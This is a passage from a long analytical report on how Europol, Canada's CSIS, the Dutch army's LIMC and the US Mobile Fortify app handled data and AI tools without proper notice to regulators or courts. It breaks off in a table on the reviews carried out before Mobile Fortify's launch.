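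Article 39 of the Europol Regulation, the 2016 law that governs the agency, requires Europol to consult the EDPS before it begins risky data processing. The EU directive places a similar duty on national police. According to the EDPS's *Opinion on a prior consultation requested by Europol*, the duty covers sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or political opinions, and new technology that presents specific risks to people's rights. Once consulted, the EDPS has up to two months to give an opinion.

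### A forensic network that became the main system

Europol set up the Computer Forensic Network in 2012 for material that its ordinary systems could not handle safely, such as very large files or copies of devices that might carry malware. Staff were supposed to filter the material there and link it to specific investigations.

The network grew quickly after the Paris attacks of November 2015, which killed 130 people. Governments expected Europol to help find the attackers' associates, and national police sent it huge quantities of data, including the phone logs of people who had merely been near the Bataclan concert hall. *They protect the law while breaking it*, by Fotiadis, Zandonini and colleagues, draws on internal documents and interviews with former officials, five of whom said that Europol's cybercrime centre effectively took control of the network. Europol says the centre and the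 IT department managed it together under a 2012 policy. The agency had also hired the US company Palantir to help build another analysis platform, but that project collapsed in 2017.

By 2019 the network held at least two petabytes (two million gigabytes), almost 420 times as much as Europol's main database for non-forensic work.

On February 15, 2019, Drewer sent a five-page note to Europol's three deputy executive directors. He reported that 99% of the agency's data was in the network, which had become "the environment of choice for all possible forms of crime analysis". Many users appeared to have administrator rights, which can let a person alter the data and the logs that record who accessed it. Drewer suspected that staff had begun some operations without an impact assessment or, where the data was sensitive, without the EDPS's approval. He warned that the EDPS might ban the processing,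 which could come close to "a complete shutdown of operational business at Europol".

Drewer had known the network existed because Europol had consulted his office about using it for the Paris task force. But nobody had consulted the office about any other non-forensic use, and he had time to examine only a sample of projects for his note. His findings prompted a security assessment, which identified 32 problems, nine of them severe. The assessment concluded that Europol would have to abandon the network in its existing form and build a new one.

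Catherine De Bolle, then Europol's executive director, informed the EDPS on April 1, about six weeks after the note. Europol says it did so "in the interest of full transparency" and that its 2012 policy already contained rules on access and logging. Those rules evidently did not work, because the assessors found administrative logs missing.

Some former officials say Europol had concealed the network's real use from the regulator until then. The documents are clearer evidence of a failure to consult the regulator. Drewer wrote only that some operations might have lacked the required approval, and his superiors reported the problem after he put it in writing. It helped that he could describe a ban they had good reason to fear.

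### The order to delete, and the law that followed

The EDPS opened an inquiry that same month. Europol was allowed to process data only about certain categories of people, such as suspects and their associates, and the EDPS's main concern was that it held data about others. A phone company's records from one neighbourhood cover thousands of people who fit none of these categories, and Europol had been keeping such datasets for years without sorting them.

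On September 17, 2020, the EDPS formally admonished Europol, the first time it had admonished any body. The EDPS (2020) called the problem "structural" in a statement to the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group, the national and European parliamentarians who monitor Europol. Member states were sending Europol datasets that it could not process properly under its own law. Europol had two months to produce an action plan and six to act, according to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law.

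Europol's response did not satisfy the EDPS, which in January 2022 ordered it to erase any dataset older than six months in which it had not categorized the people (EDPS, 2022). Europol had 12 months to comply for data it already held, Behr reported for the Scottish technology site DIGIT. The Shift News' *EU data protection watchdog orders Europol to delete massive cache* (2022) cites an estimate by The Guardian that the store contained at least four petabytes, twice the 2019 figure. It included data on at least 250,000 current or former suspects in terrorism and serious crime, and on their contacts.

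The EU's legislators changed the rules before the 12 months were up. The European Commission had proposed the change on December 9, 2020, less than three months after the admonishment. It would let Europol temporarily process data to find out whether the people in it belonged to a permitted category. EDRi's *Europol inches closer to increasing its powers despite lacking accountability* (2021) called many of the changes an attempt to legalize unlawful activity. The law passed in June 2022, five months after the deletion order. Its transitional rules allowed Europol, under certain conditions, to keep processing data it had already collected.

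A reasonable argument for the new law is that nobody can tell whether a phone number belongs to a suspect's associate without first examining it, so a legislature may decide that the old rule was unworkable. The case against the transitional rules is stronger, because they also let Europol keep data it had held in breach of the rule in force at the time. An agency that expects legislators to legalize its breaches afterward has less reason to consult anyone in advance. In the earlier numerical example, if legislators reverse every shutdown, the minimum chance of detection that leads an agency to give notice rises from 33% to 50%, the same as if the overseer could not block anything.

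The EDPS asked the EU's courts to annul the transitional rules, arguing that they undermined its independence and made its order pointless. It lost its final appeal on November 17, 2026, in a case that CDE Universitat de València (2026) lists as C-698/23 P. *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* (Alexandersson, 2026) explains that the main EU institutions can challenge any EU law, but the EDPS must show that a law directly affects its own legal position. The court found that the 2022 rules had taken away none of the regulator's formal powers, and it did not decide whether the rules were valid. Alexandersson, who writes for a Swedish digital rights campaign, objects that the regulator exists to protect other people's data, so whether it has been harmed itself is the wrong test.

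Work on the forensic network continued during the lawsuit. In late 2023 the EDPS found that the logs still did not always show whether someone had opened or changed a particular piece of data, and that its inspectors could only "infer" this. In February 2026 the EDPS told the parliamentary group that it would stop monitoring the network, although Europol had not carried out 15 of the EDPS's 150 recommendations. Those 15 concerned "issues of particular importance", including core security safeguards. Europol says it has been working since 2019 to replace the network with a new forensic environment.

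Wiewiórowski has since given one reason why such problems can last so long. He told a European Parliament committee that he can only admonish Europol or order it to stop processing data, according to Computer Weekly's *MEPs call for greater scrutiny of Europol following concerns over shadow IT*. He said an order to stop "might be really dangerous for security in Europe". By the time the EDPS learned about the forensic network, Europol depended on it so heavily that a ban would have halted most of its work. Prior consultation is supposed to avoid this by involving the regulator before the agency depends on a system.

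### Machine-learning models for EncroChat messages

The EDPS had an earlier chance to intervene, when Europol first tried to train its own machine-learning models. In 2020 police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals. Europol's main job was to pass the data between national forces, but it also kept a copy for its own analysts. The copy contained more than 60 million message exchanges, far more than the analysts could read.

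Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data* reports that Europol planned to run seven models once over the whole dataset so that analysts would have fewer messages to check. The agency started with models that other developers had already trained, including BERT, a language model, and one that scored how similar two faces were. Europol planned to train some of them further on real messages, with its own experts labelling examples and correcting the results.

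On October 21, 2020, Europol informally asked the EDPS whether it had a legal basis for this and whether it needed a prior consultation. The EDPS asked for details two days later, and Europol supplied them on November 16. (The EDPS's later opinion misprints the year of both exchanges as 2021.) On November 27, EDPS staff advised that a consultation was necessary.

Europol disagreed, arguing that its use of machine learning was not "a new type of processing operation" with specific risks for people's rights, and that training a model on operational data was not a separate operation from analysing the data. The preamble to the Europol Regulation gives this position some support, because it exempts specific operational activities, such as individual analysis projects, from prior consultation.

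But the preamble also applies the duty to new IT systems and to "any substantial changes" to them. The EDPS considered the models a substantial change in how Europol processed large amounts of personal data, because software would now prioritize decrypted messages for review. A model could also identify the wrong person or attribute one user's conduct to another. The EDPS's reading is the better one, because a keyword search and a model fail in different ways, even though they may serve the same investigation. An analyst can easily see why a search for "cocaine" returned a message, but less easily why a model ranked one user's messages above another's.

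Europol was less forthcoming about its other projects. The EDPS had asked in November for a list of them and the safeguards for using operational data in data science. Europol requested more time and promised a new policy. Its reply in January 2021 included no list and few details on safeguards, and it no longer intended to write the policy.

Accounts differ on who began the formal consultation. Computer Weekly reports that the EDPS started it unilaterally after Europol resisted, while the title of the EDPS's opinion says Europol requested it. Europol submitted an impact assessment on January 22, 2021, and asked the EDPS to treat the matter as urgent, so it was at least cooperating by then.

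The EDPS gave its opinion on March 5. It could not assess whether the project was lawful, because Europol's notification lacked any description of the processing. Among the gaps it identified were the following:

- Europol had not explained how it would make the models accurate enough, when it would retrain them, or what would happen if it trained them on incorrect data.
- The face model had scored 99.8% on a public set of photographs, but Europol had not shown that this held for people of different ethnicities and ages.
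- If a model made a mistake, the error could spread through Europol's databases. The EDPS wanted Europol to mark everything a model had produced, so that staff could trace and correct it.
- Europol's analysis system did not yet let an auditor establish who had looked at which data.

The EDPS also doubted the legal basis for training. Europol could clearly use a finished model to analyse a case, but it was less clear that adjusting the model using the case's data counted as supporting a criminal investigation, since ordinary software needs no such adjustment. The EDPS was more satisfied with the plans for human review, which it considered "meaningful", though it asked at what stage the review would happen.

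Ten EDPS inspectors went to The Hague that September. They found almost no documents on monitoring the models' training that dated from the development period. All the documents about the models' development that Europol sent the regulator were written after the work stopped, and they only partly reflected what its data scientists had done. The agency also had not considered the risks of bias or statistical error. Its analysts thought there was minimal risk that a model would wrongly implicate someone.

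The inspectors found that Europol had started developing the models before the consultation and stopped because of it, so the agency gave notice late. But Europol had itself raised the project with the regulator, which makes deliberate concealment unlikely. The missing records are a more serious problem, because an impact assessment written from memory is poor evidence of how a model was trained.

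Europol never used the models operationally. Computer Weekly attributes this to the agency's legal framework, which gave it no mandate to develop and deploy AI for criminal investigations until the June 2022 law. It is therefore unclear whether the EDPS's objections alone would have kept the models out of use. The objections did halt the project before any model had affected an investigation, whereas no regulator in the Clearview cases intervened in time to do so.

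### Consultation becomes routine

Under its new mandate, Europol drew up a plan in 2023 for 25 possible AI models, for tasks such as working out where a photograph was taken. It also consulted the EDPS more regularly. De Bolle told European lawmakers in February 2025 that the agency had submitted ten impact assessments, seven of them updates for models already in development. That May the EDPS released its *Executive summary of a Prior Consultation Opinion on Europol's 'Machine Learning Toolbox'* (2025). Europol had already used the name "Machine Learning Toolbox" in its EncroChat notification four years earlier.

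In October 2023, Europol deployed EU Cares, a system that automatically downloads reports of child abuse images from a US clearing house, compares them with Europol's records and forwards them to national police. By January 2025 it had sent 780,000 referrals. When consulted, the EDPS found that Europol had "failed to fully assess the risks" of automating this work, in which a mistake could label an innocent person as a distributor of abuse images. In response, Europol agreed to mark doubtful data as "unconfirmed", add alerts for anomalies and improve the removal of reports that the clearing house had withdrawn.

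The EDPS had less success with facial recognition. By 2023 Europol wanted to use NeoFace Watch, software from the Japanese company NEC, alongside or in place of an older in-house system. The EDPS warned that the software might be less accurate for children and that running both systems at once could give inconsistent results. It asked for a six-month pilot to find an acceptable accuracy threshold. Europol excluded children under 12 and signed a contract with NEC in October 2024.

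EDPS inspectors returned in July 2025, seven weeks after announcing their visit. Two face-matching systems were running, and the published summary of the inspection redacts their names. The older one was still producing leads from pictures that fell below Europol's current quality standard. The newer one returned 50 candidates for every search, although the EDPS had recommended a cap or a minimum score. At least 49 of those candidates are wrong if the database searched contains only one picture of the person, and all 50 are wrong if it contains none.

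The logs made errors hard to investigate. They omitted the candidates' scores and the order in which the analyst saw the candidates. By default the logging system kept only the last 250,000 entries instead of three years' worth. Europol also could not document that it had deleted facial images once their retention period ended. The inspectors had no specific criticism of the trained staff who check the matches. The inspectors made 29 recommendations, some on other subjects, such as data transfers outside the EU.

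Prior consultation does not guarantee that an agency will follow the advice it receives. But the inspectors could compare the system with their earlier recommendations and find that the cap was missing only because Europol had consulted them.

Europol's internal fundamental rights officer added little oversight. The 2022 law created the post to offset the agency's wider powers, and the first officer started in 2023. His opinions on AI tools are not binding, and in many of them he admits that "no tools exist" for assessing how AI affects fundamental rights. When Europol was planning software to recognize child abuse images, he dealt with bias in four lines. He cleared the NEC software in November 2024, a month after Europol signed the contract, though he noted that false matches could harm the right to a fair trial. Bárbara Simão of Article 19, a human rights organization that reviewed several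 of his opinions, called the role "institutionally weak".

The Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group can ask questions and request documents, but it cannot compel Europol to do anything. When its members requested a detailed report on the AI program, they received four pages on internal vetting, with nothing substantive about the systems. Europol nevertheless cited the group's scrutiny when the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU bodies, asked about Europol's secrecy. Europol also says that publishing its impact assessments could help criminals, and that experts check every AI output before anyone relies on it.

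### The "Pressure Cooker"

In May 2026, Computer Weekly, CORRECTIV and the Greek outlet Solomon reported that Europol had run a second irregular system, which staff called the Pressure Cooker. It began in the Internet Referral Unit, which looks for terrorist material online and had set up its own environment for collecting data from the internet. CORRECTIV's *They protect the law while breaking it* identifies which parts of the story come from leaked emails and which from former officials, whose identities the reporters verified but did not publish.

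| Allegation | Evidence | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| An operational unit ran the system without the IT department | A 2019 email from IT staff | Europol: the name simply refers to its official internet-facing environment |
| Staff knew in 2022 that the system was irregular and that the EDPS might find out | An email to senior officials, October 5, 2022 | Europol: it never hid any system |
| Analysts used the system to avoid the limits of EU law | Anonymous former officials | Europol: the environment operates lawfully |
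| Europol presented the same system to the EDPS in 2025 as a new tool | One anonymous former official | Europol: it was modernizing existing components |

The emails are the stronger evidence, and they contradict part of Europol's reply. They show that the Pressure Cooker was not the official system, at least when they were written. In 2019 the IT department was planning an official internet-facing environment. The unit's head used the same name for his unit's system when he requested urgent support for it, and the IT department refused. It told him that his version was "prepared in emergency mode" and that his unit managed all of it.

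According to the 2022 email, operational units used the Pressure Cooker for some activities "without proper ICT controls". The sender's department had repeatedly asked to eliminate it, but other projects usually took priority. The email supports the former officials' claim that the system lacked safeguards, but it does not establish what information analysts put there or whether they broke the law in using it.

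The case for concealment also depends on what the EDPS knew and when. Fotiadis and colleagues write that Europol hid the Pressure Cooker until 2019, but the EDPS told them that it was not made aware of the system during the inquiry it began that April. The EDPS first saw the name in Europol's IT work plan for 2022, as shorthand for a temporary environment that Europol was only proposing. If the system was already running, the plan was misleading, but officials determined to hide the system are very unlikely to have put its nickname in the plan.

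The October email suggests its author believed the EDPS still did not know the full situation. At least one email about the system reached Europol's deputy directors. None of the published emails contains an instruction to keep the regulator uninformed. The emails show that people inside Europol knew about an uncontrolled system for more than three years. They make deliberate concealment plausible but do not prove it. Rob Wainwright, who led the agency until 2018, said he did not recall any specific discussion of the matter, and De Bolle declined an interview.

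In 2025 Europol consulted the EDPS on a "Quick Response Area" for analysing internet data at short notice. The EDPS warned that it could become "a full-fledged parallel environment" and that staff might go on "fishing expeditions" for data unrelated to any investigation. Europol said that identifying such risks was a normal part of prior consultation. If the former official is right that the tool already existed, it had been operating for years before Europol consulted the EDPS.

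Another former official explained how this could happen despite inspections, which he described as "a polite conversation" rather than a raid by IT experts. That description gives too little credit to the inspectors who found the gaps in Europol's documents and face-matching logs, although they knew which systems to examine because Europol had told them. Finding an undeclared system would require direct access to the agency's network. Access was a different problem for the Homeland Security inspector general, who was refused access to databases.

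### Complaints and a larger Europol

After the reports, the EDPS returned to systems it had just finished monitoring. It acknowledged that the evidence might point to "a broader pattern of uncontrolled data processing than previously acknowledged", according to Computer Weekly's *MEPs urge European Commission to take action over Europol’s shadow IT*. Nineteen members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider withholding part of Europol's budget until the agency complied with data protection rules. Withholding funds would be the intermediate sanction that Wiewiórowski says he lacks, though the regulator would not control it. In November, *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* (Oren, 2026), published on the small news site Nexus Europa, reported that the EDPS had opened a fact-finding investigation. Europol rejects the allegations and says it is cooperating.

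In July 2026 the campaign group Front-Lex filed a complaint for three activists, asking the EDPS to ban Europol's parallel systems. It threatened to go to the EU's Court of Justice if the regulator did not respond within three months. Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data* describes stronger evidence for one of them, the Dutch activist Frank van der Linde, than for the other two. A former senior official said that Europol had processed data about van der Linde in the Pressure Cooker, and the EDPS had previously revealed that Europol tried to delete his data to avoid answering his request to see it. The other two infer from vague replies, or from the kind of data involved, that Europol may have stored their information in a parallel system.

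Front-Lex also blames the EDPS for accepting Europol's descriptions during prior consultation without checking whether the systems already existed. This criticism of the procedure is fair, but the EDPS could not easily have checked for a system that Europol had described only as a proposal.

On June 24, the Commission proposed a new law for Europol. It would double the agency's staff, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force*. Europol could exchange personal data with private companies on every type of crime within its remit, where the current rules allow this only for terrorism, extremism and online child abuse material. National police would also have to give a new cross-checking service "any data" related to those crimes. In *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight*, EDRi accuses the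 Commission of "rewarding Europol's misconduct" and normalizing unlawful practices.

Bellaert (2026), in *With greater power comes no extra accountability*, is more measured. He thinks that collecting more data is not necessarily a problem if Europol respects the law, and that a European FBI is still far off. But he finds that the proposal does not fix the existing weaknesses in Europol's accountability. The Parliament and the member states' governments could still add stronger oversight before adopting it. After the November ruling, the EDPS can challenge the adopted law in court only if the law directly affects the EDPS's own legal position.

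## Data-analysis units in Canada's intelligence service and the Dutch army

Europol itself told its regulator about the forensic network. Canada's intelligence service had spent almost ten years keeping data about people who were not suspects before the Federal Court learned of the practice in January 2016 from another oversight body's public report.

### What the Canadian centre kept

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) investigates threats such as terrorism and espionage, and needs a Federal Court warrant to intercept communications. In 2005 a CSIS task force recommended keeping all the data the service collected through investigations and warrants, so that analysts could use it in later cases. CSIS opened its Operational Data Analysis Centre in April 2006 to do that analysis.

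Under a warrant against one person, CSIS also collects other people's communications. VICE News' *This is all we could find out about Canada's super secret data* gives the example of a plumber who calls a client whose phones are tapped. The warrant's conditions required CSIS to review such a call and destroy it unless it might help to investigate a threat or a crime, or concerned Canada's defence or foreign relations. CSIS destroyed the conversation but indefinitely kept the metadata (information about the call, such as the phone number), which it called "associated data".

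The centre could learn little about the plumber from one phone number, but it combined records from many databases. The Federal Court (2016) found that the centre could draw links across more data than any human could handle, and that the results revealed intimate details about the people CSIS investigated. Most of the technical description is blacked out in the public version of the judgment.

### A duty to tell the judge

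Warrant hearings are secret, and normally only the government's side appears. A party that appears alone owes the court a duty of candour, meaning it must present all material facts, including those that hurt its case. In an earlier case, the government had argued that this duty covered only facts relevant to the legal tests for a warrant. Justice Richard Mosley rejected that argument in 2013 because it would leave judges unaware of matters that might reasonably concern them, and he found that CSIS had breached the duty. No statute required CSIS to notify the court of a new data centre, but the duty of candour had much the same effect when the centre's data was collected under the court's warrants.

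CSIS knew this from the start. In July 2006 it wrote to the responsible minister about the program, and it planned to present its new approach to the court and ask for comments. CSIS documents mention the plan until 2008 but not after, and the court found no evidence explaining why.

A CSIS lawyer told the judges about part of the practice in December 2011, at a hearing on the standard wording of warrants. At the end, Justice Simon Noël asked whether the lawyer had anything to add, and the lawyer mentioned some "minor changes" to improve the language. One inserted the word "content", so that CSIS would have to destroy only the content of an irrelevant communication. The lawyer said that CSIS kept the metadata, except from conversations between lawyers and clients, but did not mention the centre or what it did with the data.

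CSIS later cited this remark to argue that it had informed the court "clearly and transparently". The remark was accurate but incomplete. CSIS had once thought the subject needed its own presentation, but it gave the judges only a few sentences about drafting. It had a better opportunity in 2015, when Noël held six hearings at which he questioned the retention of information about outsiders. CSIS asked for time to consider the matter, obtained two extensions, and in December sent a letter that still did not disclose the practice.

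### How one overseer informed another

The Security Intelligence Review Committee, which reviewed CSIS's work after the fact, had meanwhile studied the service's use of metadata and recommended that CSIS tell the court how it kept and used the data. CSIS refused, calling the recommendation "inappropriate and unwarranted" because the law gave judges no general power to supervise the service. The committee included the exchange in its annual report, which reached parliament on January 28, 2016. The day after reading it, Noël ordered CSIS to explain in a sworn statement how it used metadata.

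Others had also known about the centre. CSIS had a privacy impact assessment from August 2010, four years after the centre opened, and in November 2012 it described the centre's data in a letter to the federal privacy commissioner's office. It is unclear from Noël's judgment how much either document revealed about people who were not targets. The memos VICE News obtained show that CSIS assured ministers it had privacy rules but avoided giving them details of the program.

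The committee's report mattered because the court, which could rule on what was lawful and set the conditions of each warrant, depended on CSIS for the facts. The committee could examine CSIS's files but could only recommend changes. Noël got the information from a published report rather than through a formal channel, so he might have missed it if the committee had made the recommendation only in a classified study.

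A senior justice official at first wrote to the chief justice that CSIS had clearly communicated the program in 2011, and that its lawyers had since drawn a judge's attention to it in two warrant applications. Noël found that this was not factual. The lawyers had added a paragraph to the written evidence but had not mentioned it at the warrant hearings. After two days of further hearings, in which two independent lawyers questioned the witnesses, the government conceded that it had not fully informed the court.

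### What the court could do

Noël ruled in October 2016 that CSIS had breached its duty of candour "again". He also ruled that keeping the associated data was illegal, because the law's "strictly necessary" limit on collecting information also applied to keeping it. He did not find that CSIS had deliberately deceived the court, calling the evidence on intent inconclusive, but he thought its refusal in 2015 might indicate that it had never meant to inform the court properly. VICE News went further, writing that the service "deliberately withheld" crucial details. The evidence proves that CSIS failed to give notice it knew it should give, but not why.

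The judgment required CSIS to change its standard warrants so that it would destroy irrelevant metadata along with the content. The judgment did not close the centre, because CSIS could still analyse lawfully kept information as much as it liked. Noël considered ordering CSIS to destroy the data it had gathered since 2006, but decided against it because he was unsure of his jurisdiction and had heard no arguments on the point.

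Michel Coulombe, the service's director, said he regretted the breach and had halted all access to the data while CSIS reviewed the ruling (CSIS, 2016). Lethbridge News Now reported that the government did not appeal. CSIS had a reasonable argument that the data was useful, and Noël accepted that it had produced new leads, but he thought parliament should decide whether its usefulness justified the intrusion.

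In *Federal Court ruling on the retention of associated data* (2016), CSIS promised new measures on candour, developed with the Department of Justice. That December, a government witness told parliament that officials were taking advice from outside experts and would have to give judges more context (openparliament.ca, 2016). In 2020, the Federal Court found that CSIS had breached its duty of candour again by relying on information from probably illegal operations without saying so.

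### The 2019 reforms

Parliament changed the data rules and the oversight system in June 2019. The new rules allow CSIS to keep some datasets about people who pose no threat, but only after approval. CSIS generally has 90 days to evaluate a new dataset that is not publicly available. If the data mostly concerns Canadians or people in Canada, the Federal Court must authorize CSIS to keep it. The law therefore lets CSIS do some of what Noël had stopped, but CSIS cannot avoid the need for the court's authorization by describing a change as minor.

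The law also created an Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge who must approve certain ministerial decisions before they take effect, including decisions about which kinds of Canadian datasets CSIS may collect. The commissioner can therefore block these decisions, a power the old review committee lacked.

The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) replaced the committee, which could review only CSIS. NSIRA can examine national security work in any federal department, so it can follow data or software from one agency to another. It can see almost everything except cabinet secrets, but it still only makes recommendations. In 2025 it began a government-wide study, the *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which it listed as in progress that December.

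### A Dutch army unit without a legal basis

The Dutch army set up the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre in March 2020, as covid-19 spread through the Netherlands. An official inquiry by the Onderzoekscommissie LIMC, *Grondslag gezocht* ("Legal basis sought"), later found that the centre had operated for eight months without legal authority.

On March 19 the army's commander ordered the centre to help the army understand the crisis so that it could support civilian authorities. The next day a subordinate commander expanded the task to include writing reports for civilian decision-makers and serving as an experiment in "information-driven operations", a way of using data in conflict that the armed forces had wanted to develop for years. The centre sent out its first report five days later.

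The early reports covered infections and intensive-care beds. Later ones covered arson attacks on 5G phone masts, young people's compliance with covid rules, and disinformation, including stories about Bill Gates. One concerned a planned demonstration in The Hague. By November the centre had produced 87 reports. At its longest, the mailing list had 94 addresses, including some at the police and several ministries.

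For the disinformation reports, an analyst entered search terms into a media-monitoring tool. The tool gathered news articles and people's comments on the Facebook pages of companies and organizations. It returned word clouds and sentiment scores, which classed reactions as positive, negative or neutral. The tool processed the underlying personal data, although the analyst did not see it.

The centre's reports also named 50 people a total of 104 times and in some cases gave their political opinions. Those named included politicians, researchers and participants in public debate. The inquiry found no sign that the centre had searched for particular individuals or kept profiles of them. It judged the amount of personal data to be limited, though nobody had kept the records needed to measure it.

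### The legal basis the army claimed

The Dutch constitution gives the government supreme authority over the armed forces, so the army cannot deploy itself at home. A civilian authority must ask for help, and the defence minister must approve. The army sought such a request from the national counterterrorism coordinator, the police and the regional safety authorities, but never obtained one. The centre kept working without one.

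Some in the army thought they needed no request because the centre was only preparing soldiers for possible deployment, which the army may do on its own authority. The inquiry agreed that the army could create the centre without the minister's approval, but found that the centre's work was a deployment because it had answered questions from civilian bodies from the beginning. The work would have been unlawful even if it had involved no personal data.

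### Who knew, and who was left off the mailing list

The defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, heard about the centre at a briefing in late March 2020 and at a meeting with the army's commander in April. But nobody properly explained the legal problem to her until after the press had exposed the centre. In August, officials drafted a note for her, but the ministry's legal director held it back because it offered no solutions. At a briefing later that month, officials voiced concerns about the centre's legal status and promised her a written explanation, which never came.

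Lawyers had raised the problem before the centre existed. In February an army lawyer advised that this kind of analysis needed a decision by the minister. In late March the legal director called the army's commander and reported that they had agreed to hold off on open-source intelligence work until the police asked for help, but the centre carried on.

The lawyers, policy officials and privacy specialists who had objected were not on the centre's mailing list. Some spent months discussing the terms on which the centre might begin studying disinformation, unaware that it had already begun. Policy officials at the ministry found out in July, when one of them received a report through an official at another ministry.

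On August 26 the two sides finally met. They kept no formal minutes, and some participants left believing the centre would close. But the army only stopped sending reports to all but a few addresses outside the ministry. In September the subordinate commander asked to keep the centre for at least another year.

This looks more like a series of decisions not to press the matter than a plan to deceive the minister. The inquiry blamed poor communication, the pressure of the pandemic, outdated rules and leaders who did not take legal advice seriously enough. But ignorance is unlikely to explain why the centre continued after August, because senior officials had by then discussed the missing legal basis.

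### The data protection officer and the newspaper

The ministry's data protection officer should have been able to find the problem early. The army had to record its processing of personal data in a register and complete an impact assessment beforehand, but it did neither. An assessment could have shown whether the ministry needed to consult the outside regulator first, a step Europol took late. The officer had planned to inspect the intelligence unit that supplied most of the centre's staff, but the pandemic prevented the visit.

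In 2020 the whole army had, in practice, one working privacy coordinator below the officer's level. After a conversation with the army's privacy staff, the centre's analysts mistakenly believed that their monitoring tool processed no personal data. The lawyers knew that the centre had no legal basis, but nobody shared the privacy staff's advice with them or wrote it down.

The newspaper NRC exposed the centre on November 15, after the minister had approved an interview with its commander. The ministry replied that the centre kept to the law, but internal emails show that senior officials already knew it had acted without a legal basis. This is the strongest evidence of deception in the case, although the ministry made the statement to the public, and the inquiry does not establish whether the people who wrote it knew it was false.

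The data protection officer opened an investigation because of the press reports, according to the officer's account in Ministerie van Defensie (2021). On November 26 the minister suspended the centre's collection and analysis while she waited for the results. The officer had no power to order the suspension, but the newspaper article and the announced investigation led to it within 11 days. Internal legal advice had not stopped the work in eight months.

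The officer concluded in March 2021 that the centre had not intended to process personal data but had picked it up as "by-catch", with no legal basis. Computable reported that Bijleveld accepted the findings. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, she acknowledged that the activities had lacked a basis. She also apologized to the people whose statements the centre had collected.

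The inquiry concluded that the army should have halted the centre by June, when the first wave had passed and the reports were starting to cover politically sensitive subjects. The army's best defence is that it acted in an emergency and supplied useful information about hospitals. The inquiry sympathized with that early work, and with the army's complaint that laws separating war from peace don't suit constant cyberattacks and disinformation.

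The army formally disbanded the centre in March 2022 and turned its remaining staff into a group preparing a successor. By the time the inquiry's report went to parliament with Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2023), the ministry had strengthened its legal and privacy staff and revised some procedures. The inquiry called for further changes, including new legislation and a written plan for every experiment setting out its risks and safeguards. It also noted that the affair had left soldiers unsure what information they could collect at all.

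### When a change is "minor" or a unit "experimental"

In Canada, CSIS changed what information it kept and presented the change to judges as a technical correction to a warrant. The judges received a form of notice but did not understand the change's importance. A judge told that a lawyer has improved a warrant's wording has little reason to ask whether a data-analysis centre depends on the new word.

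Unlike the Canadian service, the Dutch army did not have to present its "experiment" label to an outside overseer. It could lawfully create an experimental unit on its own authority, and nobody marked when the experiment became an operation. In its progress reports, the centre rated the maturity of the new concept at level two, with level five as the goal. But it acknowledged in the same reports that the covid task completely determined how it worked.

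Salima Belhaj, a member of parliament, accused the ministry of running a military operation on Dutch soil under the guise of an experiment, according to the record of the Tweede Kamer. Onderzoekscommissie LIMC was milder, finding that the army's leaders had not sufficiently realized what problems the double task would cause. That is plausible for the first weeks, but less so after the lawyers' repeated warnings. The army had already been through a similar dispute in December 2019, when it chose not to publicize a new open-source intelligence company because the company's methods had no legal framework.

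An agency can easily avoid a notification duty that depends on what it calls a project, even in good faith. The US exemption for pilots at least requires a chief AI officer's certificate, so someone outside the project has to look at it. A firmer rule would require notice when a unit first handles real people's data or sends its results to someone who will act on them. Under that rule, the Dutch army would have had to give notice by March 25, 2020, the day of the centre's first report, and CSIS in 2006.

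## Mobile Fortify: a US immigration face-scanning app and the privacy reviews it did not receive

The Dutch defence ministry's data protection officer began investigating the army's centre only after a newspaper exposed it. In the United States, the privacy officers of two immigration agencies knew about Mobile Fortify, a face-scanning phone app, before agents began using it on May 20, 2025. The officers wrote that the app required a privacy impact assessment, then approved the app without producing a new assessment.

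Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which polices the border, developed the app. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, also uses it. Both agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

### Why a match is only a lead

An agent photographs someone's face, and the app sends the picture to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which compares it with stored images. CBP had previously used such technology mainly at ports of entry. If no face matches, the agent can photograph the person's fingertips and search the department's main biometric database. A match can return a name, date of birth, immigration file number, family relationships and possible citizenship, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*.

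The app also records where the agent took the picture. CBP keeps every picture for 15 years, even if it matches nobody or shows a US citizen. 404 Media's *You Can’t Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE’s Facial Recognition App* reported, citing an internal document, that people cannot refuse a scan.

ICE describes the app's results as "possible matches" in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*. This description is accurate because the app compares one photo with a whole gallery, which 404 Media put at 200 million images in July 2025. DHS gives no error rate in its public entry on the app, but with a gallery that size, even one false match per 100 million comparisons would produce an average of two wrong candidates per search. Street photos are also often lower in quality than photos taken at a border desk.

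WIRED reported in February 2026 that the app cannot verify who people are, according to Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn’t Do What DHS Says*. An agent needs independent evidence, such as a passport, to confirm a candidate match. In a letter to DHS, the privacy group EPIC (2025) and 24 other organizations pointed out that CBP and the airport security agency check identity documents when there is a problem with a match.

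ICE officials, however, have called a match in Mobile Fortify a "definitive" determination of a person's status, according to Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026). The 25 organizations objected that agents could apparently trust a match over contrary evidence. As an example, they cited a US citizen whom ICE had wrongly judged deportable after "biometric confirmation of his identity". But the press reported that case in April 2025, a month before the app's official launch, so it is better evidence that ICE trusts biometric matches than that this app made an error.

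Courts may not share that trust in face matches. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let a man's lawsuit proceed against a detective who had allegedly arrested him for check fraud based only on a face match. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests that rest only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling concerns a criminal arrest by local police, so it does not settle what immigration agents may do.

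### The reviews before launch

| Step | What the rules required | What the agencies did |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy threshold analysis | A short screening form before use | Completed it before the launch |
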